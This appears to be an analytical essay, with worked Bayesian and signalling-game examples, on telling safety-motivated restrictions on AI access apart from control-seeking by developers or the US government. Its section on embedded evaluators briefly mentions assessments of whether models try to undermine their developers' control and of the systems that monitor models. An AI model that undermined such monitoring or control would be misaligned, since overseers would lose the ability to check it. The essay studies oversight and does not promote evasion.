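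A refusal to publish the weights of a leading model is also very weak evidence of control-seeking, because publication is irreversible. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that publishing would do 10 units of good and a 10% chance that it would do 50 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 4 units on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50). If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the good to 8 units, waiting is worth 7.2 (0.9 × 8), because the developer would publish only if the model proved safe. A sincere developer would therefore hold back even though it expected publication to do more good than harm. A control-seeker would hold back too, as would a company that sells access, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

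That argument works only if the developer learns something by waiting. If it publishes a year later and still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, the delay has reduced the value from 4 units to 2.2. Anyone who defends a refusal on these grounds should be able to say what tests are under way and what result would change the decision.

The argument is also weaker for old models. According to Masnick, Anthropic has never published the weights of any model. Fear of misuse doesn't explain well why a company would withhold a model less capable than ones people can already download. Commercial habit or a wish to keep training methods secret might explain it, and neither requires an ambition to control AI.

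A developer that keeps its own weights private leaves rivals free to build and release alternatives, whereas a ban on publishing weights would remove those alternatives. Amodei opposes such a ban, which is some evidence against control-seeking, although mandatory tests could have a similar effect if open models could never pass them. If Anthropic began to support rules against publishing models no more dangerous than those already available, that would be much better evidence of control-seeking than its decision to keep Claude's weights private.

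## Choosing features that a control-seeker could not cheaply copy

A control-seeker could copy the baseline, so a restriction could match it exactly, as Anthropic's written rules for security professionals nearly do, and still be an attempt to gain control. To distinguish a control-seeker from a developer restricting access for safety, an observer needs to look for features that a control-seeker would rather leave out, even though leaving them out looks suspicious.

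### The signalling condition

The economist Michael Spence worked out in the 1970s when such features can exist, using education as the example. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is. They can infer it from a degree, even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided less able people find the degree so hard to earn that the higher wage isn't worth the effort.

For a restriction on AI, let B be what a developer gains if outsiders believe that its motive is safety. The gain might be lighter regulation, or keeping staff who would otherwise resign. A feature separates sincere developers from control-seekers when

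*cost to a sincere developer ≤ B < cost to a control-seeker*

Suppose B is 10, in whatever units the developer uses to weigh its interests. The costs below are also illustrative.

| Feature | Cost to a sincere developer | Cost to a control-seeker | Who adopts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for access | 1 | 2 | Both |
| A reviewer who can order wider release | 4 | 15 | Only the sincere developer |

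A control-seeker loses twice as much by publishing criteria, because they make it harder to favour allies, but it still loses only 2 to gain 10, so both developers publish them. This is *pooling*, where both types behave alike and an observer learns nothing from what they do.

A sincere developer that accepts the reviewer gives up some staff time and risks a mistaken order, but it meant to widen access eventually anyway. A control-seeker could lose the exclusive access it wants, so it prefers to go without the reviewer and put up with the distrust. This is *separation*, in which the two types reveal themselves by behaving differently.

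An expensive feature may not distinguish a control-seeker from a sincere developer. If a donation costs both the same amount and they gain equally from it, either both will make it or neither will. For example, the $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source security organisations would have cost a control-seeker the same amount.

The same feature can also stop working when B changes. If a planned stock market listing raised the value of a good reputation from 10 to 20, a control-seeker would accept the reviewer as well. If hardly anyone cared about the developer's motives and B fell to 3, even a sincere developer wouldn't accept one.

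In practice, some sincere developers would refuse the reviewer and some control-seekers would accept. Suppose 60% of sincere developers and 10% of control-seekers would accept. If an observer initially puts the probability of control-seeking at 5%, acceptance lowers it to 0.9% and refusal raises it to 10.6%. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance because many sincere developers would also refuse, perhaps thinking the reviewer is slow or incompetent.

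### When the control-seeker has more to gain

Spence's condition, in this simple form, assumes that being believed is worth the same to both types. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why it may be worth more to the type with bad intentions. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If it fails, those states might start a war to stop it from acquiring such AI.

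In the model, c is the cost of the war to the United States. A restrained United States would accept a cost of up to c to avoid the war, and an aggressive one would accept up to c + V, where V is what it gains by dominating its rivals later. Any *sunk cost* (one incurred at the start, whatever happens afterwards) high enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore deter the restrained type too. If c is 10 and V is 20, the restrained type will accept up to 10 and the aggressive type up to 30.

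AI developers could face a similar problem, with harsh regulation in place of war. A sincere developer would lose some money and freedom under such regulation, but a control-seeker would also lose its chance of exclusive control. If being believed is worth 10 to the sincere developer and 30 to the control-seeker, the reviewer in the table no longer separates them, because the control-seeker would accept a loss of 15 to gain 30.

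Patell and Guest find more promise in penalties that fall only on a state that abuses its power. If the penalty is at least as large as V, the gain from attacking, an aggressive state has no reason to attack. Aggressive and non-aggressive states then both agree to the penalty in advance, and neither attacks. An outsider still can't tell them apart, but has much less reason to worry. A reviewer who could reliably end exclusive access would have a similar effect on a developer. Having such a reviewer wouldn't prove that the developer was sincere, but an insincere one would gain little by pretending.

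Such a reviewer also has an advantage over a fixed fine. Patell and Guest warn that a penalty that looks huge today may look trivial to someone AI has made vastly richer or more powerful. Losing exclusive access becomes a heavier penalty as the capability becomes more valuable, but only if the reviewer can still enforce the order by then.

### Reforms that could be power grabs

Citizens face the same difficulty when a government changes the rules that constrain it. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, try to explain how voters who oppose authoritarian rule can nevertheless help to bring it about. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, a review of models of how elected leaders dismantle democracy, set out a simple version:

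1. The government is a closet autocrat with probability α. Otherwise it is an ideologue, which wants big policy changes but no extra power for its own sake. The government knows which it is, and the voters don't.
2. It proposes an institutional reform of size ρ, between 0 and 1. A larger reform lets it move policy further, and both types want to move policy as far as they can. The autocrat also values the reform for the power grabs it makes possible later.
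3. The voters want policy to move by β, which is less than the government wants. Their loss is the square of the gap between the policy they get and β, plus ρ² if the government turns out to be autocratic.
4. After seeing the reform, they either keep the government or replace it with a challenger who leaves policy at 0.

Since either type will push policy to the limit ρ, the voters keep the government as long as (ρ − β)² + αρ² ≤ β², which simplifies to ρ ≤ 2β/(1 + α). They tolerate larger reforms when they want more change, and smaller ones when they think an autocrat is more likely.

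When β = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the voters will accept a reform of up to 0.83, so in the pooling case both types of government propose exactly 0.83. The voters therefore learn nothing about the government's type from the proposal. They re-elect it because they like the policy enough to accept a 20% risk of re-electing an autocrat.

Voters can sometimes set a stricter limit that makes the types behave differently, and so tell them apart, but they give up some of the policy change they wanted. Similarly, a public that tolerated only very mild restrictions on AI might expose more control-seekers, but it would have less protection from dangerous models.

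The model was developed with Poland in mind. *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa, 2020) describes how the Law and Justice party, which came to power in 2015, sent constitutional judges into early retirement and installed its own sympathisers. The party said it was finishing the removal of communist influence. This claim had some basis, because the constitutional court had earlier struck down laws to vet judges for collaboration with the communist regime. The real grievance made the reform look plausible, much as real danger makes a restriction on AI look plausible. Nalepa's survey data suggest that people strongly committed to the rule of law could still approve of the party, especially if they believed its explanation.

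Experiments in Poland give the theory some support. Chiopris and colleagues report that their survey experiment clearly supports the model's predictions. Chiopris and Nalepa (2024), in *Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability*, ran another around the 2019 elections. They found that when people were unsure of a government's intentions, those with less experience of democracy were more likely to re-elect one that was making sweeping changes. But partisanship also affects how voters judge intentions. *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power* reports a Polish experiment in which people thought that reforms to checks and balances were well meant when their own party proposed them and malicious when the other side did. People who already like or dislike an AI company probably judge its restrictions in the same way.

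Would-be autocrats also have reason to choose ambiguous methods, which the legal scholar Ozan Varol calls "stealth authoritarianism". According to Varol (2015), other countries began to punish open repression after the Cold War, so a new generation of leaders turned to laws of the kind that democracies also have. A libel suit against a newspaper or a tax case against an opponent can be proper, but a leader can also use either to silence critics. Varol thinks the usual tools for promoting democracy are of limited use against this. In Spence's terms, legal form is a poor signal because it is easy to copy, and a control-seeker could use a list of approved forms to decide what to copy.

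The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that even people who want to defend democracy often disagree about whether a threat exists. Agreement is harder still when they distrust whoever raises the alarm. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo in which voters have to judge the critic's motives as well as the government's. Caution doesn't necessarily help honest critics, because if they speak up only when they are sure, a larger share of the accusations voters hear comes from dishonest ones. The same problem arises in AI, where many critics of Anthropic's restrictions sell competing products.

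### Where the comparison with AI fails

The comparison between governments and AI companies is useful mainly for showing the structure of the problem. In the model of Chiopris and colleagues, the threat of losing an election keeps reforms below the voters' limit, but nobody outside an AI company can vote out its management. Customers can leave, but they may care more about the model's quality than about who controls it, and a company that wants exclusive use of a capability may not need to sell it to them.

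An elected government starts under constraints and has to remove them, which usually leaves a public record. But an AI company has exclusive access to its own models by default, so there may be no reform to examine.

Voters who reject a reform can return to the old policy, but if a developer makes a dangerous AI model widely available to prove its good faith, the harm may be permanent. An observer of AI should therefore accept more restriction than an equally suspicious voter should accept in the voting model.

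Political scientists also have many past cases to learn from. *Autocratic Legalism*, an article about elected leaders who dismantle constitutions by law, concedes that autocracy may not be obvious at first, but argues that people can learn to spot it because these leaders borrow tactics from one another. No AI company has yet used exclusive access to seize power, so nobody knows what the usual sequence of steps would be. The comparison with elected leaders is closer when a government restricts access to AI, because courts, elections and legal precedents apply.

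### Costly signals from AI developers

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied signalling theory to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without some loss, and it describes four kinds. The last column of the table below adds Spence's question.

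| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples from CSET | Does it cost a control-seeker more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Promises to test AI models | Only if breaking the promise is expensive |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Test facilities, licensing and registration | Usually not |
| Instalment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Yes, if the checks would expose what it is doing |
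| Reducible costs | At the start, with some of it recovered later | Investment in more interpretable models | Only if good conduct is what recovers the money |

CSET found such signals valuable but easy to misread. A sender may not realise how costly a signal is, and companies may count costs differently from governments. Openness makes a signal easier to believe but can conflict with privacy and security.

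One of the study's three cases, on companies that build language models, contrasted OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. The system card had done little to convince people that OpenAI cared about safety. Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it until the following March. By waiting, it gave up publicity and probably investment.

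Neither signal has kept its meaning. Long system cards have become routine. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published 244 pages about Mythos Preview in April 2026. Publishing a card is now little evidence of a developer's motive, although what the card discloses can still hurt the developer. Anthropic disclosed the hidden gate on AI research in its June card and had to abandon the secrecy within two days.

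The meaning of holding a model back has changed even more. In 2022 a chatbot was valuable mainly because people could use it, so a company that wanted power or money had good reason to release it. Anthropic gave up an early lead by holding its model back that year. A model like Mythos is also valuable to whoever can keep it from others, so by 2026 holding one back could give a control-seeker exactly what it wanted. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had already listed such problems, including how easily someone could fake a signal and how the signal's meaning shifts with context and over time.

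Delaying Claude didn't bind Anthropic later, either. Some people took the delay to mean that the company would never push the frontier forward, and they felt misled in 2024 when it advertised Claude 3 as better than its rivals' models. Others replied that Anthropic had never promised this. Both sides were arguing about what the delay had implied, and a signal without written terms is open to that kind of dispute.

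PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the written terms of Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if its protections fell behind. In CSET's scheme, this promise was an example of "tying hands". Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company pointed to its competitors and blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

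Anyone who makes a promise like this can lose no more than they would lose by withdrawing it. If keeping the promise would set a control-seeker back 15 units, but dropping it would bring only 3 units of harm from bad press, then the control-seeker risks only 3 units by making it, and any control-seeker could do so. Anthropic's list of policy versions includes three more that took effect by 26 May, about three months after the February rewrite. Frequent revision may be sensible in such a fast-moving field, but a policy that the company can rewrite this often restrains it only as long as it chooses.

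Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is weak evidence about its motives. Pausing while rivals continue puts even a sincere developer at a much greater disadvantage. If that disadvantage rises from 4 to 12 while the benefit of being believed stays at 10, sincere developers drop the pledge along with everyone else. Anthropic's explanation fits this, though a control-seeker would have given the same one. The pledge was also about building models, not about who may use them.

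Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is evidence about how far to trust voluntary promises, including promises about access. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since Anthropic did keep several of its promises about Mythos. But keeping those required fairly little sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped the pause pledge when keeping it seemed to require much more. An observer can reasonably rely on a developer's promise until keeping it would hurt the developer about as much as breaking it.

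### Drift

A developer can pass a good test of sincerity and still become a control-seeker later, much as the main purpose of Merabishvili's detention in Georgia changed over time. New leaders may have different aims, or existing leaders may come to enjoy a position they had accepted reluctantly.

Patell and Guest call this a *type shift* and give a formal limit on how much of it an observer can tolerate. Suppose an outsider is certain that a state is restrained today, but thinks it will turn aggressive with probability p. Trusting the state makes sense only if p is at most what the outsider would lose by acting against it, divided by the harm the state would do if it turned aggressive.

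In a version for a developer, where acting has a downside of 2 and the harm is 20, the limit is 10%. If the chance of drift is 3% each quarter, the cumulative chance reaches 8.7% after three quarters and 11.5% after four. Even perfect proof of sincerity in January would therefore stop being sufficient before the end of the year. The real rate of drift is unknown, and it probably rises as exclusive access becomes more valuable.

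Drift can also happen through a series of steps that each look acceptable. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Howell and others in which a government keeps asking for more authority and a legislature or court could refuse. The legislature or court usually disagrees with the government, but would want it to have the extra power in an emergency. It therefore allows a moderate increase, and the government, now in a stronger position, asks for a larger one. Regulators might treat AI developers the same way, because if the next model could be dangerous enough to need a lockdown, regulators have some reason not to fight a smaller restriction on this one.

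People seem to react slowly when restrictions tighten step by step. In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) reports an experiment in which Americans were slower to punish leaders whose offences against democracy grew gradually worse than leaders whose offences became milder. A developer that cut its number of users by 10% each quarter might never attract much attention, yet fewer than half would remain after seven quarters. An observer should therefore compare each change with the terms in force when the restriction began, as well as with the terms just before the change.

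Because of drift, features that keep working matter more than gestures made at the start. A donation in April is evidence about the company at that time, but a reviewer with a standing power to order wider release also constrains whoever runs the company in October, including anyone who joined after it accepted the arrangement. If those people can easily dismiss the reviewer, though, a control-seeker would find the arrangement no harder to accept than the pause pledge.

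## Checking the procedure behind a restriction

Nine procedural features are worth checking, including a standing reviewer. An observer can check some on the day a developer announces a restriction and others once people have applied for access. Checking the remaining few requires someone inside the company.

### Why a missing feature is usually stronger evidence

Suppose 90% of sincere developers publish their criteria for access. So do 60% of control-seekers, because publishing costs them little. With 2,000 developers, 100 of them control-seekers, these illustrative rates give:

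| | Control-seekers (of 100) | Sincere developers (of 1,900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of control-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes criteria | 60 | 1,710 | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| Does not publish | 40 | 190 | 4 | 17% |

An observer who initially sees a 5% chance that a developer is seeking control should be only slightly reassured if the developer publishes criteria for its restriction, but noticeably more suspicious if it doesn't. Even so, 190 of the 230 developers without published criteria are sincere.

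Let s be the share of sincere developers with a feature and k the smaller share of control-seekers with it. Finding the feature divides the odds of control-seeking by s/k, and finding it missing multiplies them by (1 − k)/(1 − s). Absence is the stronger evidence whenever s + k is more than 1, as with published criteria, where the sum is 1.5. In the earlier example, 60% of sincere developers and 10% of control-seekers accepted a reviewer who can order wider release. The sum is 0.7, so acceptance is stronger evidence than refusal. Most features are easy enough for control-seekers to adopt that they resemble published criteria, and an observer learns more when they are missing. The exceptions are features that burden a control-seeker much more than a sincere developer.

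A missing feature is weaker evidence of control-seeking when sincere developers have a good reason to leave it out. If published criteria would show attackers which credentials to forge, perhaps only 50% of sincere developers and 40% of control-seekers would publish them. The likelihood ratio for not publishing then falls from 4 to 1.2. Several missing features may also have a single cause. Two absences with a ratio of 4 each would raise the probability of control-seeking from 5% to 46% if they were independent, but a small team in a hurry could easily omit both.

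### What an observer can check at the announcement

An observer can most easily check whether the developer has stated a hazard and given evidence for it. As with staged release, outsiders can test a claim about a specific hazard. A control-seeker can fake this by running the tests itself and publishing only the alarming results, so an observer should also check whether the evidence supports the claim. METR (2026) did this with an Anthropic report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a small survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The same kind of check would work on a claim that a model is too dangerous to release. A sincere developer may have to keep some evidence from the public, such as a working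 exploit, but it can usually show this to an independent tester.

*Published eligibility criteria* let a rejected applicant compare its own case with the rules. The White House's framework for model releases is unpublished, so applicants cannot do this. A control-seeker can still publish criteria that are vague enough to permit any decision (such as "trusted partners"), tailor them to exclude one rival without naming it, or publish good criteria and ignore them. Sincere developers may need to hide how they detect impostors, but that doesn't justify hiding which kinds of people are eligible.

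### What becomes visible once people apply

*Like treatment of like applicants* is the best test of whether the criteria actually determine who gets access. A reviewer can compare how the developer treats a friend with how it treats an equally qualified rival or critic. Outsiders could set up this comparison themselves, as investigators of housing discrimination do when they send matched pairs of applicants to the same landlord. A developer can fake like treatment by admitting one famous critic and turning away the rest, or by approving everyone but making some wait for months. Unequal treatment is sometimes justified. For example, a rival has more reason to distil the model, though the developer could try closer monitoring or a cap on requests before refusing access.

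A sincere developer should also choose the least restrictive measure that makes a request safe enough. If logging a risky request would do that, refusing it needs some other explanation. Control-seekers can get around this test by setting a standard that only a total restriction could meet, such as no misuse at all. A sincere developer may restrict too much at first, as Anthropic may have done with biology, but that excuse gets weaker with time, especially if nobody is building a narrower safeguard.

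*An end date or end condition* shows whether the developer expects to give up its exclusive position. A control-seeker usually fakes this with a condition that only it can judge, or a deadline that it keeps extending. A sincere developer often cannot say when a hazard will end, but it can set a date on which the restriction lapses unless it gives fresh reasons. The number of renewals then helps distinguish the two. If a sincere developer renews half the time and a control-seeker 95% of the time, three renewals in a row are 6.9 times as likely from a control-seeker, which raises a 5% probability of control-seeking to 27%. This overstates the evidence if the hazard is lasting, since a sincere developer would then renew every time too.

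If the developer gives refused applicants *reasons and an appeal*, it has to connect each refusal to its own criteria, and the applicants can compare their letters. A form letter doesn't give real reasons, and an appeal isn't a real review if the team that made the original decision hears it. A sincere developer may not want to tell a suspected criminal what in the application raised suspicion, but it can still name the criterion the applicant failed and let an independent person see the rest of its reasons.

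### What requires someone inside

*Records open to inspection* make it possible to check the features above after the fact. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record every consequential decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. A supervisor would read the full record and the public would read a summary. The developer would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it left out of the summary. The proposal mainly covers decisions to train or deploy a model, but it would work equally well for decisions about who may use one. The obvious way to fake a record is to write it after the decision. The paper warns that an objection logged late shows only that someone heard it, not that it could have changed the outcome. It suggests counting how many decisions changed after a challenge,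 which is harder to fake by editing the records. A sincere developer may still lack good records because it is disorganised or its lawyers worry about lawsuits.

*Outside review by someone the restrictor cannot dismiss or silence* is the most valuable feature because such a reviewer can check all the others. A developer can imitate this review by choosing a friendly reviewer, asking a narrow question or keeping the right to edit the answer. A developer may also have honest reasons to hesitate to allow it. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work with several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Other industries reduce this kind of risk by having reviewers read sensitive documents in a supervised room on site.

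Finally, *limits should bind insiders too*. If a model is too dangerous for outsiders, unsupervised use by the developer's own staff is also a hazard. A developer that ignores this seems more worried about other people having the ability than about the ability itself. Rules for staff are easy to fake if senior people can exempt themselves or edit the logs. Staff sometimes need a model without the restrictions, but a sincere developer can still require them to state a purpose and keep a record of their use.

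### The "disguised restriction" test in trade law

Trade judges have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A country may ban an import to protect health or wildlife, or it may use those aims as an excuse to protect its own producers. Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lists acceptable aims. Its opening clause adds that a country must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that amounts to "a disguised restriction on international trade". Judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) first ask whether a measure serves one of the listed aims, and then whether the country applies it as the opening clause requires.

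*US–Shrimp* (1998) was about a ban meant to protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. The United States made its own trawlers fit a device that lets turtles escape, and it banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted the conservation aim and noted that American trawlers were under a similar obligation. It ruled against the United States anyway, because of how officials ran the scheme:

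- They required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, whatever their local conditions. They even turned away shrimp from boats that had used the right device if the country was uncertified.
- They negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others.
- They gave countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt, and everyone else four months.
- They gave applicants no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

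The Appellate Body found that this was arbitrary and unjustifiable discrimination, so it never decided whether the ban was also a disguised restriction. The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and made a serious effort to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme.

In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres* (2007), the European Communities challenged a Brazilian ban on imported retreaded tyres. Retreads wear out sooner than new tyres and so create more waste tyres, which catch fire and collect water where disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. To decide whether the ban was necessary, the judges used a version of the least-restrictive-means test. The European Communities had to name a milder alternative, and Brazil could answer that it would protect people less well or that Brazil could not feasibly adopt it. The European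 Communities suggested better ways of disposing of waste tyres, but these carried risks and did not prevent the waste, so Brazil won on the question of necessity.

Brazil lost because of its exceptions. It let in retreads from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, and its courts had allowed domestic firms to import used tyres for retreading. A lower panel had excused the Mercosur exception because Brazil was obeying a Mercosur tribunal's ruling and few tyres were coming in. The Appellate Body instead asked whether the reason for the exception was related to protecting health. It found that obeying a trade ruling was not, and that the small number of tyres did not excuse the exception.

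In *US–Shrimp* and *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, the Appellate Body largely avoided the question of motive, even though the word "disguised" seems to raise it. It could find discrimination without deciding what either government privately wanted. The WTO panel in *EC–Asbestos* (2000) did say that a disguise implies an intention, but it proposed to infer that intention from the design and structure of the measure.

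Someone judging an AI restriction can ask the same question about its exceptions, namely whether the reason for admitting a user has anything to do with the hazard. A developer that exempts an investor may have an ordinary commercial reason and still fail this test, so failing doesn't prove bad faith, as Brazil's case shows. Passing doesn't prove good faith either. Brazil complied in 2009 by refusing import licences for used and retreaded tyres from every country, which ended the discrimination by closing the market further. An AI developer could likewise treat everyone equally by refusing everyone, which might suit a control-seeker. Someone checking for equal treatment therefore also needs to ask whether a milder restriction would be enough.

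The WTO's judges could also compare both sides' evidence and rule against a government. A security firm that Anthropic turns away has no such judge to appeal to. The closest thing the frontier developers have to outside judges is a few evaluators who began working inside the companies in late 2026.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of their risk assessments. The six staff members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

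METR has used this freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer whom Anthropic could silence would probably not have published that disagreement.

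The redactions were heavier than "some" suggests, though. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. The motive for withholding such information could be safety, commercial advantage or control-seeking. Readers cannot tell which without seeing what Anthropic removed, so they have to rely on METR's judgement.

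OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, the programme includes Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk, including how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
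| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the systems that monitor models | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
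| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits could be ordinary caution in a first trial, but an employee who knew of a dishonest restriction would be unlikely to want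 OpenAI to know about the conversation before it happened.

The assessors have some protection against being silenced. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement.

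Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether they can see more than it first agreed to. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

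These rights to disclose are valuable because they let outsiders see when a feature is missing. In an earlier pilot, which produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have left without anyone announcing it. If one had left, outsiders could have learned nothing from its absence. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design.

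A company can end its arrangement with any evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR's staff are too close socially to Anthropic's to count as independent by the standards of accountancy. METR is more independent financially. It takes no funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, though it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

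Gyges is right about formal authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly say that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. They also note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks it supervised and only later became binding law. Until something similar happens in AI, the evaluators' main protection is the bad publicity a company would get for throwing them out. That may deter a company from dismissing them over a minor criticism, but it probably wouldn't deter a control-seeker with a great deal to lose.

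### Whether anyone reviews access decisions

In their descriptions of the role, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly asks evaluators to check who gets a model and who is refused. OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use", which leaves out most decisions about customers. Anthropic's terms are broader. Amodei says the role includes verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, which might include published rules for access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how the company builds and deploys its models. METR could perhaps look into a suspicious refusal under those terms, but neither company has said it wants anyone to.

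Some existing work bears on control-seeking. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research helps show how much insiders gain from exclusive use of the best models, but much of that evidence is redacted. At OpenAI, Transluce's findings about internal-only models, which have the most exclusive access, will go to the board committee, but Transluce cannot publish them.

A review of access decisions would need different material from a review of alignment. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated several kinds of audit. Extra data and computing power helped auditors more than seeing the model's internals when they were estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but seeing the internals was decisive for catching a developer that swapped one answer for another. Both experiments used small, specially trained models, not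 application files. Still, someone checking whether similar applicants were treated alike would probably need many files and hardly any contact with the model, plus a way to ensure that the developer hadn't chosen which files to hand over. Security is therefore a weaker reason to refuse this review than to refuse a technical one.

The reviewer does not need a very large number of files. Suppose a developer turns down 40% of ordinary applicants and 60% of equally qualified rivals and critics. In a random sample of 50 files from each group, the expected gap of 20 percentage points is about twice its standard error, which is enough to justify a closer look. With 100 files from each group, it is nearly three times. A programme with a few dozen applicants would be too small for this comparison, so the reviewer would have to read the individual cases. Either way, the reviewer could publish the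 refusal rates without naming an applicant or revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Anthropic and OpenAI could add this task to agreements they already have. If one of them declined, that would be only weak evidence of control-seeking, because such reviews are not yet normal among sincere developers. Suppose 10% of sincere developers and 1% of control-seekers would agree to a review. A control-seeker would then be only 1.1 times as likely as a sincere developer to decline, but one-tenth as likely to agree, so agreeing would lower the probability of control-seeking from 5% to about 0.5%.

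## Worked judgement: the US government's control of model releases in 2026

Between April and August 2026 the US government objected to one company's list of users, forced that company's newest models off the market, asked another company to delay a launch, and wrote secret rules for reviewing new models. Critics see an attempt to take control of the most powerful AI. Officials say they were guarding against hackers and that companies still decide what to release. As Davidson pointed out, a government has to intervene heavily to get exclusive access. These interventions left letters, orders and witnesses, so outsiders have more to examine than when a company declines to share.

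### Seventy organisations and an executive order

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence service, was already using Mythos. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that computing power was not a constraint.

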